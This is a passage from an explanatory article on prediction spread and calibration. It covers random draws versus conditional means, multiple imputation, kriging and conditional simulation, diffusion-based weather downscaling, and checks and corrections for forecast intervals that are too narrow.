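|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured results | 1 | 2 | 1 | 14.4% |
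| Constrained Bayes estimates | 0.71 | 1 | 0.59 | 6.7% |
| Bayes estimates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.7% |
| True effects | | 1 | | 6.7% |

A health ministry that wants to know how many hospitals have an effect above 1.5 would count 144 from the measured results and 17 from the Bayes estimates. The constrained estimates give the correct number, 67, and their MSE is only 17 percent larger than that of the Bayes estimates. Their variance must match that of the true effects, which the ministry can estimate by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the measured results. Matching the variance of the measured results instead would make the estimates vary too much, because that variance includes noise.

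The constrained estimates give the right number of exceptional hospitals but don't identify them reliably. Fewer than half of the 67 hospitals with an estimate above 1.5 would truly be above 1.5. A patient choosing a hospital, or an inspector deciding whether to close one, should use that hospital's Bayes estimate and its uncertainty.

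## Adding the missing variation as random draws

Variance inflation makes predictions vary enough by exaggerating what the forecaster knows. A random draw instead keeps the best prediction and adds noise to stand for what the forecaster doesn't know:

random draw = conditional mean + noise.

The noise added to each prediction averages zero and has the same variance as the prediction errors, which is (1 − r²) × Var(y) for a best-fit line. A pupil with a prediction of 62 gets 62 plus a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8, which might give 55 or 71. Across all pupils, the predictions have a variance of 36 and the noise has a variance of 64, so the draws have a variance of 100, the same as the real marks. About 2.3 percent of the draws are above 70, as with the real marks.

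The draws also have the same relation to coursework as the real marks. Both rise by 6 on average for each standard deviation of coursework and have a correlation of 0.6 with it, while inflated predictions rise by 10 and have a correlation of 1. Among pupils with a prediction of 62, 16 percent of the real marks and 16 percent of the draws are above 70.

Adding noise can't repair predictions that have shrunk too much. The school could raise the variance of the cautious forecaster's predictions from 9 to 100 by adding noise with a variance of 91, but the draws would still rise by only 3 marks per standard deviation of coursework. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on generative models, points out that any error that adds variance can satisfy a check on the variance alone. The school should therefore recalibrate before adding noise, and estimate the noise variance from held-out cases, because an overfitted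 model's errors are smaller on its training data than on new cases.

### The price of one draw

Write the outcome as m + e and the draw as m + e*, where m is the conditional mean, e is the real error and e* is the added noise. When the school subtracts the draw from the outcome, m cancels and e − e* remains. The two are independent and have the same variance, so their variances add up:

MSE of one draw = 2(1 − r²) × Var(y).

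For the school, random draws have an MSE of 64 + 64 = 128, twice that of the conditional mean. Inflated predictions have an MSE of 80, and predicting 50 for everybody gives 100. A draw has a lower MSE than a constant prediction only if the correlation is above 0.71. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017), which deals with restoring damaged images, proves that the MSE doubles whenever the draw comes from the true distribution of outcomes given the available information, even if the distributions aren't normal or the relationships aren't linear.

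Inflation is the better choice for someone who needs only the right spread. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) shows that other estimates, too, can often match the outcome distribution as well as random draws do, with a smaller MSE. Random draws are worth using, despite their larger MSE, when the user also needs the right relation between the outcomes and the predictors.

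Averaging more draws for the same pupil also reduces the extra error. The average of n draws has an MSE of 64 × (1 + 1/n), which is 70.4 for 10 draws and 65.3 for 50. The standard deviation of the draws estimates the uncertainty in the pupil's mark, and the share of draws above 70 estimates the chance that the mark is above 70.

Averaging the draws produces a shrunken prediction again. *Generative and deterministic deep learning models comparison for fine-scale precipitation retrievals* (2026) estimates rainfall from satellite images and averages 50 draws for each place. The averages worked well for light and moderate rain but didn't improve the estimates of heavy rain.

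Draws are most useful as input to another model. Suppose a forecaster predicts a river level of 62 with an error standard deviation of 8, and houses flood above 70. A damage model run once on 62 predicts no damage. Run on 1,000 draws, it predicts damage in about 160 of them, and the average damage across all the runs estimates the expected loss.

### Filling gaps in data

Statisticians use random draws to fill in missing values. Suppose 1,000 pupils hand in coursework, but a random 400 of them miss the exam because of flu. If the school instead fills each gap with the pupil's predicted mark, the filled marks have a variance of 36, so the variance of all 1,000 drops from 100 to 74. The share above 70 falls from 2.3 to 1.4 percent. The correlation between coursework and exam marks rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because 400 pupils lie exactly on the regression line.

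Stochastic regression imputation adds noise with a standard deviation of 8 to each filled mark, which corrects all three figures. The method assumes that the absent pupils would have scored like other pupils with the same coursework. If pupils stayed away because they expected to fail, the filled marks would be too high with or without noise. Van Buuren (2007) therefore asks that filled values also reflect what is known about why the data are missing, in *Multiple imputation of discrete and continuous data by fully conditional specification*.

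Filling in each missing mark once with random noise still makes the results look too certain, because the school's software treats the 400 invented marks as real. It calculates a standard error of 10/√1000 = 0.32 for the average mark, but the true figure is 0.41, so a 95 percent interval would contain the true average only about 87 percent of the time. The course slides *Missing Values in Clinical Research* say the fills should reflect both the scatter of individual marks around the regression line and the uncertainty in the estimated line.

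Multiple imputation, which the statistician Donald Rubin set out in a 1987 book, accounts for both:

1. Fit the regression to the 600 complete records, then randomly draw a slope, an intercept and an error variance from the range of values that the data support.
2. Predict the missing marks from that line and add noise to each.
3. Repeat this to get m completed datasets, and run the same analysis on each.
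4. Average the m results, and calculate the variance of that average as W + (1 + 1/m) × B.

W is the average of the squared standard errors from the separate analyses, and B is the variance of the results between datasets. In the example, W is 0.100 and B is about 0.043. With 20 datasets the total is 0.145, which gives the correct standard error of 0.38. This is smaller than 0.41 because averaging over 20 fills removes most of the noise that a single fill adds. If the school used the same fitted line for every dataset, B would be only 0.026 and the standard error would be 0.36, which is too small.

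Not every analyst has to do the extra work. The review *Multiple Imputation* (2018) notes that everyone who analyses a public data file can use the same set of filled datasets, so differences between their results don't come from how they handled missing values.

### Maps that are too smooth

Geostatisticians face the same choice when they map something between measured points, such as the ore content of rock between boreholes. Their standard method, kriging, predicts each point as a weighted average of the measurements, with weights that depend on how quickly the correlation falls with distance. If the ore content follows a bell curve, the kriged value is the conditional mean given the measurements.

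Suppose ore content averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between two points d metres apart is e^(−d/100). Two boreholes 200 metres apart both give 70. Halfway between them the kriged value is 63, and its error has a standard deviation of 8.7. A kriged map therefore matches the boreholes but varies less than the ore does between them, so a mining company that used it to count rich blocks would usually count too few.

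Conditional simulation draws whole maps instead. Prudden, Robinson and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Downscaling to Chaotic Weather Regimes Using Spatially Conditioned Gaussian Random Fields*, give the formula

s = μ + C^½ w,

where μ is the kriged map written as a list of numbers, C is the table of covariances between the errors at every pair of points, and w is a list of independent random numbers with variance 1. C^½ is a matrix that gives C when multiplied by its own transpose. Multiplying w by it mixes the random numbers so that neighbouring points get similar noise. At the boreholes the error variance is zero, so every simulated map matches the measurements there.

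Prudden and colleagues applied this to a measure of heat and moisture in the air over Britain and Ireland. They averaged maps from a 2.2-kilometre weather model over larger blocks, then tried to reconstruct the detail. Each randomly drawn map had the same block averages as the original. With blocks of about 10 kilometres, the conditional mean had an MSE of 0.009 and the draws had an MSE of 0.018, twice as much. With 20-kilometre blocks, the MSEs were 0.025 and 0.041. At both block sizes, the draws had a more realistic mix of large and small features than the conditional mean.

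The 20-kilometre figures also allow a rough check on the noise. *PRISM* shows that the MSE of a draw equals the MSE of the conditional mean plus the noise variance. The noise variance was therefore about 0.016, or 64 percent of what it should have been.

### Noise for a river basin

Noise with the right variance at each place and on each day can still give the wrong variance for totals over a river basin or a month. In the earlier example, 20 rain gauges each have a standard deviation of 10, and any two have a correlation of 0.6. Suppose a coarse weather model makes one prediction for the whole basin, and that prediction has a standard deviation of 6. It accounts for only part of the correlation between gauges, so the noise at any two gauges must have a correlation of 0.375 to supply the rest.

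| Noise at the 20 gauges | SD of the basin average | Basin average exceeded on 1 day in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 64.0 |
| Independent | 6.3 | 64.6 |
| Correlation of 0.375 | 7.9 | 68.3 |
| Identical | 10.0 | 73.3 |

Independent noise gives each gauge the right variance, but it mostly cancels out across the basin, so the average is almost as smooth as with no noise. Adding the same noise to every gauge overstates the extremes as much as inflation does. To get the right correlation, the hydrologist can draw one random number shared by all the gauges and a separate one for each gauge. The noise at each gauge is then 0.61 times the shared number plus 0.79 times its own number, with the sum multiplied by 8.

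Droughts and long floods also depend on how the noise is correlated over time. If the basin's noise has a correlation of 0.7 from one day to the next, its 30-day average has a standard deviation of 2.1. Drawing independent noise each day lowers this to 0.9 and makes long wet or dry periods too rare.

Weather generators, which produce artificial daily weather for models of crops and rivers, include this persistence. A simple one might set the chance of rain at 60 percent after a wet day and 20 percent after a dry day, then draw the amount of rain on each wet day from a skewed distribution that can't go below zero. With these probabilities, a third of days are wet, and dry spells last five days on average. If every day had a one-in-three chance of rain regardless of the day before, dry spells would average three days, and the share lasting ten days or more would fall from 13 to 3 percent.

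In climate studies, the generator's probabilities can depend on the large-scale weather of the day. Hewitson, Jack and Coop (2013), in *Addressing deterministic and stochastic variance in statistical downscaling*, split local variation into a part the global model determines and a remainder that may be random. They warn that ignoring any source of the variation could seriously mislead studies of river flow, extreme events and multi-year droughts.

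*EnScale* (Schillinger, Samarin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much independent noise harms simulated rainfall over central Europe. One method drew a value separately at each grid point, and at single points it scored almost as well as the best methods. But for the highest rainfall in each patch of 10 by 10 points, its error was 11.4 millimetres a day, compared with 6.2 for a network that added no noise and 4.9 for the paper's own model. The highest of 100 independent draws is nearly always too high, so badly structured noise can produce larger errors than no noise.

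### Models that learn the noise

The random variation in a rain map is hard to describe with a formula because showers are patchy, skewed and shaped by mountains. Generative models learn it from examples. To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to real maps in many small steps, and a neural network learns to remove it, using the coarse map as a guide. To make a new map, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Different starting noise gives a different fine-scale map for the same coarse one.

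Some systems generate the variation separately from the conditional mean. CorrDiff, for example, uses one network to predict the mean and a diffusion model to generate the variation around it.

Schillinger and colleagues train their model, EnScale, with a score that rewards the right amount of noise:

average distance from draw to outcome − ½ × average distance between two draws.

Suppose the school draws marks for pupils with a predicted mark of 62, whose real marks have a standard deviation of 8. With no noise, the score is 6.4 (lower is better). It falls to 4.9 with a noise standard deviation of 4, reaches its minimum of 4.5 at 8, and rises to 5.2 at 16. The score is worse with too little noise because the second term is small, and worse with too much because the first term is large. A network trained on squared error would learn to add no noise.

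One version of EnScale generates each day separately and understates the correlation between consecutive days. The other also uses the map it generated for the previous day, and it reproduces the correlation closely. CorrDiff uses the same starting noise for every day in a series, so its rain, wind and sunshine persist for too long.

### What generated detail costs

If the noise has the same spread as the errors, a single draw has twice the mean squared error of the conditional mean, so its root mean squared error is 1.41 times as large. The mean absolute error is also 1.41 times as large when the errors follow a bell curve. If the error of a single generated map exceeds that of the conditional mean by more than this factor, the extra error is larger than the theory predicts.

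*IPSL-AID* (Kingston, Boucher and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model to add detail to coarse global weather maps. *China Regional 3km Downscaling Based on Residual Corrective Diffusion Model* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses CorrDiff to refine maps of China from 25 to 3 kilometres. The table compares one draw with the mean forecast in both studies and in EnScale. For EnScale, the error is the square root of the summed squared errors over a whole map.

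| Study and variable | Error of mean forecast | Error of one draw | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingston and colleagues, temperature (°C) | 0.52 | 0.71 | 1.37 |
| Kingston and colleagues, east-west wind (m/s) | 0.62 | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| Sun and colleagues, temperature (°C) | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.27 |
| Sun and colleagues, east-west wind (m/s) | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.40 |
| Schillinger and colleagues, temperature (°C) | 245 | 351 | 1.43 |
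| Schillinger and colleagues, rain (mm/day) | 610 | 826 | 1.35 |

Kingston and colleagues average only ten draws to get their mean forecast, so the expected ratio there is 1.35. Most of the ratios are close to their theoretical values, so the larger errors are normal for a draw and not a sign that the generative models are poor. The lower ratios suggest slightly too little noise, which is consistent with Kingston and colleagues' finding that their draws are somewhat too alike.

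The whole set of draws usually scores better than the mean forecast. The continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better, equals the absolute error when a forecast is a single number, so it can compare a set of draws with a single forecast. In a smaller test by Sun and colleagues, the score for east-west wind near the ground was 0.55 metres per second for the draws and 0.73 for the mean forecast.

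Generating the maps also takes more computing. EnScale takes 1.75 hours on one processor to produce ten versions of a century of daily maps, and CorrDiff takes 36 hours.

### How much variation comes back

The draws have larger errors, but they vary about as much as real weather. For wind, the standard deviation was 5.64 metres per second in the real data, 5.26 in Kingston and colleagues' coarse maps and 5.63 in their generated maps. For hourly rainfall, the 99.5th percentile was 2.43 millimetres in the real data, 2.45 in the generated maps and 2.15 in maps from a network trained on squared error.

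Other systems recover only part of the missing detail. *Efficient Analog-Initialized Latent Transport for Spatially Coherent Probabilistic Downscaling* (2026) measures how strongly winds converge or spread apart near the ground. The model without noise produced about 43 percent of the reference strength, and one random draw produced about 54 percent. For wind rotation, the figures were 70 and 79 percent.

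Adding fine detail to a forecast doesn't correct its large-scale errors. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) tested forecasts of two extreme rain events in Switzerland, made up to three weeks ahead. Diffusion models generally gave a more realistic mix of large and small features than the forecasts they started from, but they left the large-scale patterns almost unchanged. *Downscaling weather forecasts from Low- to High-Resolution with Diffusion Models* (2026) refined ten-member ensemble forecasts from 100-kilometre to 30-kilometre resolution. It also produced realistic small features, but found no gain in accuracy for weather higher in the atmosphere.

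How much this matters depends on how much the coarse input leaves undetermined. Schillinger and colleagues estimated the spatial scale of the variation in their regional maps when the only input is a global climate model. About 94 percent of the temperature variance and 64 percent of the rain variance lay in patterns of about 170 kilometres and larger. A method that only sharpens the global map would miss most of that variation. The members of an ensemble weather forecast already have different large-scale patterns, so adding detail to each member is more reasonable.

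A forecast with a smaller average error can also have less realistic detail. For Typhoon Khanun in 2023, Sun and colleagues refined an AI weather model's wind forecast with a regression network. The refined forecast had a mean absolute error of 2.18 metres per second, compared with 5.24 for China's physics-based regional model, but it showed the smoothest storm of all the forecasts. The diffusion model restored part of the storm's sharpness. A sharp feature in one draw is only one possibility, so a forecaster should look at many draws before warning a particular town.

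#### The heaviest rain

In *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches*, Legasa, Doury and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the improvement in extremes comes from the noise. They trained four networks to imitate a regional climate model's rainfall over France and tested them on simulated weather for 2005 to 2100. One network made a single map per day and was trained with an error penalty suited to skewed rainfall. In 95 percent of places, its 99th percentile of rain was no more than 13 percent too low. Comparing diffusion models only with networks trained on squared error, as many studies do, therefore overstates the benefit of the noise.

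The two diffusion models still did better on the distribution of rain, especially over areas of several grid points. The average of 50 of their maps also had a smaller error than the single-map network, 3.2 to 3.3 millimetres compared with 3.5.

On the day with the heaviest rain at any one grid point, the single-map network underestimated rainfall by up to 149 millimetres. Legasa and colleagues generated 1,000 maps of that day with each diffusion model. Even the wettest of them was too low by up to 51 millimetres for one model and 55 for the other. The researchers conclude that none of the models reliably covers the most extreme events.

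The size of the gap supports them, but the test uses days chosen by their outcome. In 96 years there are about 35,000 days, and at any given place even a perfect model's 1,000 draws would all fall below the actual rainfall on about 35 of them. The most extreme day on record is likely to be one of those 35. A fairer test would count all the days when the rain exceeds every draw and compare that count with 35.

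## Forecast distributions and intervals that are too narrow

Random draws vary enough only if the forecast distribution behind them is wide enough, and many forecast distributions are not. For a well-calibrated forecast, the law of total variance gives a simple identity:

variance of the forecast means + average forecast variance = variance of the outcomes.

For the school's calibrated forecaster, this is 36 + 64 = 100.

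Now suppose an overconfident forecaster makes the same predictions but states an error standard deviation of 5 when it is really 8. The identity gives 36 + 25 = 61, which is 39 short of the actual variance of 100. The forecaster's 90 percent intervals, based on a bell curve, extend 1.645 standard deviations, or 8.2 marks, either side of the prediction, but they contain only about 70 percent of the marks. The average forecast chance of a mark above 70 is 0.5 percent, while 2.3 percent of pupils score that high.

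### Why distributions come out too narrow

**Training errors.** In the earlier overfitting example, where the school fits a model with ten coursework scores to 100 past pupils, the training errors have an average variance of about 57 and the errors for new pupils about 72. Intervals meant to cover 90 percent of new marks cover only 86 percent if they are based on the training errors. The gap is much larger for flexible models such as neural networks.

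**Uncertain parameters and models.** Textbook formulas for intervals often assume that the estimated slopes and the chosen model are correct, so they leave out the error in estimating the slopes and the error in choosing the model. If a forecaster tries ten models and keeps the one that fits best, another sample might have favoured a different model.

**Fat tails.** Large errors are often more common than a bell curve implies. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 8 but follow Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails. Bell-curve intervals at the 90 percent level then cover 92 percent of marks, slightly too many, but those at the 99.9 percent level miss about 1 mark in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. A forecaster who checks only the 90 percent intervals will not detect this problem.

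Intervals can become too narrow when conditions change. If a new exam format raises the standard deviation of the errors from 8 to 10, the old 90 percent intervals cover 81 percent of marks.

Forecast errors build up over successive steps, so intervals sized for one step ahead are too narrow for later steps. In the earlier example, a series carries forward 0.8 of its distance from the average at each step. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, the error standard deviation is 6 one step ahead and 9.9 ten steps ahead. Intervals sized to cover 90 percent of outcomes one step ahead cover only 68 percent ten steps ahead.

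In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in time series foundation models, which are trained on many kinds of series so that they can forecast new ones without further training. Some predict a limited number of steps at a time and then continue from their own output. Feeding back only the median forecast treats a guess as data. Better methods feed back several quantiles or many random paths, but all the models that continued from their own output were still overconfident over long horizons. When the models predicted blocks of 16 or 32 steps and fed back quantiles, the share of outcomes inside the intervals was often at least 15 percentage points below the stated level. Random paths did better, as did models that could predict the whole horizon at once.

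**Shared faults in an ensemble.** Forecasters measure uncertainty by the spread of an ensemble, a set of forecasts of the same event. Suppose the forecast errors have a variance of 64, with 40 from uncertain starting conditions and 24 from faults in the model. Runs of the model from different starting points all share its faults, so their variance is only 40 and their 90 percent intervals cover 81 percent of outcomes. Starting every run from the same point also makes intervals too narrow. The members of *HRRRCast* (2025), an AI model for regional weather, differ only in the random noise its diffusion model starts from, and their spread is about 60 percent of the size of their errors.

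### Measured coverage

The 1987 paper *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* tested intervals on 1,001 series from a well-known forecasting contest. During model fitting, the share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical share, but in forecasting it was much higher for the great majority of series, horizons and methods. Intervals from exponential smoothing, which forecasts with weighted averages of past values, covered between 71 and 87 percent of outcomes instead of the intended 95, according to *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post on the statistician Rob Hyndman's blog, Hyndsight.

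Coverage also depends on the kind of series. The results in *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) imply that 90 percent intervals from ARIMA, a standard method that predicts a series from its own past, covered 90 percent of outcomes in one group of series but 76 percent in another. In the second group, 7.6 percent of outcomes fell below the forecasts' 1st percentile.

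Newer models are better calibrated on average, but their calibration varies widely. Adler and colleagues tested five foundation models on six datasets and found no systematic overconfidence in short-range forecasts. The gap between stated and actual probabilities was mostly about 5 percentage points or less. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 models on 55 dataset configurations. The average gap was about 5 points for the best models and 15 for the worst, Sundial, whose 80 percent intervals covered only 40 percent of outcomes.

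*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) measured the coverage of three AI weather ensembles, GenCast, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM, for temperature and rain from 2022 to 2024. Here too, the intervals were too narrow in most cases, but NeuralGCM's rain intervals were sometimes too wide.

### Checking the width

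#### Coverage

The simplest check is to count how many outcomes fall inside the stated intervals. With 100 independent cases and a true coverage of 90 percent, the observed coverage has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the overconfident forecaster's 70 percent would be easy to detect.

Prediction intervals can have about the right coverage overall but the wrong coverage in every group. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 4 for half the pupils and 10.6 for the other half. A forecaster who uses 8 for all of them gets 90 percent intervals that cover 89 percent of marks overall, but 99.9 percent in the first half and 79 percent in the second. Forecasters should therefore also check coverage separately for groups that can be identified in advance, such as those defined by lead time, season or predicted value.

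Very wide intervals also pass a coverage check easily. The interval score guards against this by adding a penalty for misses to the width:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside,

where α is the share of misses allowed, or 0.1 for a 90 percent interval. Lower is better. The M4 forecasting competition used a scaled version of it along with the gap between actual and nominal coverage, as *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019) describes.

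#### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below the one that occurred. If the forecast for a pupil's score is a normal distribution with mean 62 and standard deviation 8, and the pupil scores 70, the PIT value is 0.84. If forecasts are calibrated, PIT values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat.

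The overconfident forecaster's histogram is U-shaped. About 21 percent of the PIT values fall in the lowest tenth of the range and 21 percent in the highest, instead of 10 percent in each, and the two middle tenths get about 6 percent each. Intervals that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and predictions that are always too low or too high produce a slope. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) measures the spread of the PIT values by their variance. The variance is 0.083 for a flat histogram and 0.128 for the overconfident forecaster.

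A U-shape can have other causes. If the stated spread is right but predictions are 6 marks too high for half the classes and 6 too low for the others, each outer tenth gets 16 percent of marks. Widening the distributions would flatten the histogram, but correcting the two biases would give better forecasts. *Forecasting* (2020), a review, warns that the number of bars must be chosen carefully for small samples, since chance alone makes a histogram with many bars look uneven.

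#### Rank histograms

Many ensembles provide a list of members instead of a smooth distribution. The forecaster can sort the members and record the outcome's position among them. Nine members create ten possible positions, and each should contain a tenth of the outcomes. If the overconfident forecaster drew nine marks per pupil, about 19 percent of the real marks would be below all nine and another 19 percent above.

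An AI ensemble can pass this check. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that the two outermost positions together held 3.1 to 5.5 percent of cases one day ahead and 4.6 to 5.2 percent ten days ahead. The ideal is 4 percent.

#### The spread-to-error ratio

For a reliable ensemble with n members, the expected MSE of the ensemble mean is (1 + 1/n) times the average variance among the members. Forecasters therefore calculate

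spread-to-error ratio = √[(1 + 1/n) × average ensemble variance / MSE of the ensemble mean],

with n − 1 as the divisor in each ensemble's variance. A ratio below 1 suggests that the ensemble is too narrow. If errors follow a bell curve and the spread is the same in every case, a ratio of 0.6, like HRRRCast's, means that 90 percent intervals cover about 68 percent of outcomes.

The 16-member rain forecasts in *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) had a ratio of about 0.43 at every lead time, which would imply coverage of about 52 percent. But short-range rain ensembles don't have to be this narrow. *Spread/Error relationship and spatial error structure of precipitation ensemble nowcasting* (2026) found ratios of variance to squared error close to 1 for both a generative model and a classical method at scales above 5 kilometres.

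Narrowness often varies with lead time. The end-to-end ensemble with the nearly flat rank histograms had ratios of only 0.43 to 0.68 for its estimate of the current weather and 0.91 to 1.10 one day ahead. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) describes a model that was too spread out at first and too narrow from about 24 to 200 hours ahead, and suggests that part of the narrowness came from leaving out uncertainty about the starting conditions.

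A constant bias also lowers the ratio by raising the MSE, which makes an ensemble look too narrow, so the forecaster should remove it first. Noise in the observations has the same effect, and the forecaster can correct for it by subtracting the variance of the measurement error from the MSE. For example, if the school's ensemble has a variance of 64 but random marking errors add 16 to the MSE, the ratio is only 0.89 even when the ensemble is reliable.

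#### Wrong forecasts that pass

The table applies the checks to five forecasters. The cautious and bold ones make the same predictions as before, but they also state the true size of their errors. The last forecaster gives every pupil the same distribution, centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 10.

| | Variance of means + stated variance | Coverage of 90% intervals | PIT values in each outer tenth | Spread-to-error ratio | Average interval score |
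|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 100 | 90% | 10% | 1 | 33.0 |
| Overconfident | 61 | 70% | 21% | 0.63 | 41.7 |
| Cautious | 82 | 90% | 10% | 1 | 35.2 |
| Bold | 180 | 90% | 10% | 1 | 36.9 |
| Same for everyone | 100 | 90% | 10% | 1 | 41.2 |

The bold forecaster passes the coverage, PIT and spread-to-error checks. But when this forecaster predicts 70, the stated chance of a mark above 70 is 50 percent, while the real chance is 16 percent. The identity can be used to detect this fault, because the two variances add up to 180 instead of 100, and it can also be used to detect the cautious forecaster's fault.

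Suppose a forecast has no constant bias, and let S be its average stated variance. If the forecast satisfies the identity, S = Var(y) − Var(ŷ). If it passes the spread-to-error check, S = MSE = Var(y) + Var(ŷ) − 2Cov(y, ŷ). If it does both, then Cov(y, ŷ) = Var(ŷ), so the recalibration slope is 1. Together, the two checks therefore test the predictions' spread as well as the stated uncertainty.

The forecaster who treats all pupils alike passes even these two checks, with a forecast that is calibrated but ignores the coursework. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) notes that forecasts from long-term averages and from a perfect weather model would both have flat PIT histograms. The interval score distinguishes them because it rewards narrow intervals that still contain the outcomes.

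Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, make the same argument for weather ensembles. They write the average ensemble variance as the total variance of one member, over all forecasts, minus the covariance between members, so an ensemble can have the right spread around its mean and still have too much total variance. They found this in Canadian five-day temperature forecasts over the southeastern United States. After they removed the average bias, the spread matched the errors and the rank histogram was nearly flat, but the ensemble still predicted unusually high temperatures too often.

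Sometimes an ensemble that looks too narrow needs less spread. In one of Dirkson and Buehner's cases, each member had twice the standard deviation of the truth, and the correlation was 0.9 both between members and between each member and the truth. If the truth has a variance of 1, the spread variance is 0.4 and the ensemble mean's MSE is about 1. The ratio of spread to RMSE is therefore 0.63, and the rank histogram is U-shaped. Adding noise to each member would fix the ratio and the histogram, but it would increase a total variance that is already too large. The right correction halves every member's distance from the long-run average, which cuts the spread variance to 0.1 and the MSE to about 0.1.

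This kind of exaggeration also occurs in the time series models. In the 14-model test, forecasts tended to be too extreme in both directions, and the errors cancelled in the overall coverage. When Moirai-Small predicted pollution peaks, 27 percent of outcomes were below its 10th percentile.

### Too little noise in downscaling

CorrDiff, the two-stage model from the previous section, for example, learns its uncertainty from training errors. Its diffusion model is trained on the errors of its mean network, which are too small because that network has already fitted the training maps closely.

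Kim, Dean and Soma (2026), in *Mind the Residual Gap*, measured the problem on winds at five stratospheric levels over the northeastern United States. The network's average squared error was 0.55 on the training data and 4.29 on new data. If the diffusion model reproduced the training errors perfectly and those errors averaged zero for every input, the spread-to-error ratio on new data would be √(0.55/4.29), or 0.36. They measured a ratio of 0.32 for CorrDiff.

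Their remedy, ReMatch, changes what the diffusion model learns from:

1. Train the mean network on part of the data and calculate its errors on a separate calibration year.
2. Match each training map with calibration maps that have similar errors and similar coarse weather, using optimal transport, a method for pairing two sets of items at the lowest total cost.
3. Replace each training error with a weighted average of the matched calibration errors.
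4. Train the diffusion model on these replacements together with the original calibration errors.

The replacements raised the average squared error in training from 0.55 to 2.19, which is about half the value needed for new data. The table gives results for 600 test maps with 12 draws each. RMSE is the square root of the MSE, and lower is better for both RMSE and the continuous ranked probability score.

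| | Spread-to-error ratio | RMSE | Continuous ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrDiff | 0.32 | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| Diffusion model without a mean network | 0.64 | 1.86 | 1.19 |
| ReMatch, same type of mean network as CorrDiff | 0.63 | 1.81 | 1.16 |
| ReMatch, stronger mean network | 0.72 | 1.72 | 1.10 |

ReMatch doubled CorrDiff's ratio without making the average forecast worse, but its draws still vary too little. With the same type of mean network, ReMatch's ratio was no better than that of a diffusion model without a mean network, so its advantage over that model was accuracy. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from step 3, where averaging several error maps cancels some of their variation. The method needs calibration data that resemble future cases. In a separate test with simulated turbulence, CorrDiff's ratio fell as Kim and colleagues made the coarse input more biased,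 and ReMatch helped most where the bias was strongest.

### Widening the distributions

Forecasters can also correct a distribution after the model produces it, using past forecasts and outcomes held out of training. They should check the recalibration slope first, because if the forecasts are too extreme, widening their distributions hides the error without fixing it.

#### Scaling factors and relabelled quantiles

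A single factor is enough if every distribution is too narrow by the same proportion. The forecaster divides each past error by its stated standard deviation and takes the root mean square of the results:

k = √[average of ((y − ŷ)/s)²].

For the overconfident forecaster, k is 8/5 = 1.6, and multiplying each stated standard deviation by 1.6 gives the intervals the right coverage. With 100 cases and bell-shaped errors, the estimate of k has a standard error of about 7 percent.

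Relabelling the quantiles makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. The overconfident forecaster's 2nd percentile is 10.25 below the prediction, but 10% of marks fall below there. The correction relabels that point as the 10th percentile and treats the other quantiles the same way.

The evaluation of 14 time series models fitted such a correction to the earliest fifth of each record and tested it on the rest. For Chronos-2 on a set of Seattle traffic data, the correction raised the coverage of 90 percent intervals from 77 to 91 percent. Across models, it reduced the overall gap between stated and actual probabilities by 37 percent, but the average gap at individual lead times by only 19 percent. One set of labels can't correct intervals that are too narrow at one lead time and too wide at another. Choosing the fitting cases at random from the whole record cut the overall gap by 67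 percent, but this overstates the benefit in practice because a real forecaster has only past data.

#### Ensemble model output statistics

Ensemble model output statistics, or EMOS, corrects the mean and the variance together. It replaces the ensemble with the bell curve

N(a + b × x̄, c + d × S²),

where x̄ is the ensemble mean, S² is the ensemble variance, and the forecaster estimates a, b, c and d from past cases. The terms a and b are a recalibration line. The term c adds uncertainty that the ensemble always misses, and d determines how much the spread of the members counts. With c = 24 and d = 2.5, an ensemble variance of 16 becomes 64, and one of 4 becomes 34. If the spread carries no information about the size of the errors, the estimate of d will be close to zero and every forecast gets the same variance.

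Asch and colleagues estimated the four EMOS parameters at each point on the map by minimizing the continuous ranked probability score over the latest 30 days. For rain, they used a skewed distribution that gives exactly zero rain its own probability. EMOS generally improved coverage, but less than conformal prediction did. EMOS is limited by the assumed shape of its distribution and by the small number of recent cases, which may contain no extremes.

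EMOS produces a separate curve for each place, so the members no longer form weather maps. Member-by-member calibration, which Dirkson and Buehner use, keeps them:

corrected member = α × ensemble mean + β × (member − ensemble mean),

with all values measured as distances from the long-run average. The forecaster chooses α and β so that the members have the same total variance as the outcomes and the spread matches the errors. The school's overconfident forecaster needs α = 1 and β = 1.6. Each member keeps its rank within the ensemble, so a member that is wet in one valley usually remains relatively wet in the next.

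#### Bayesian model averaging

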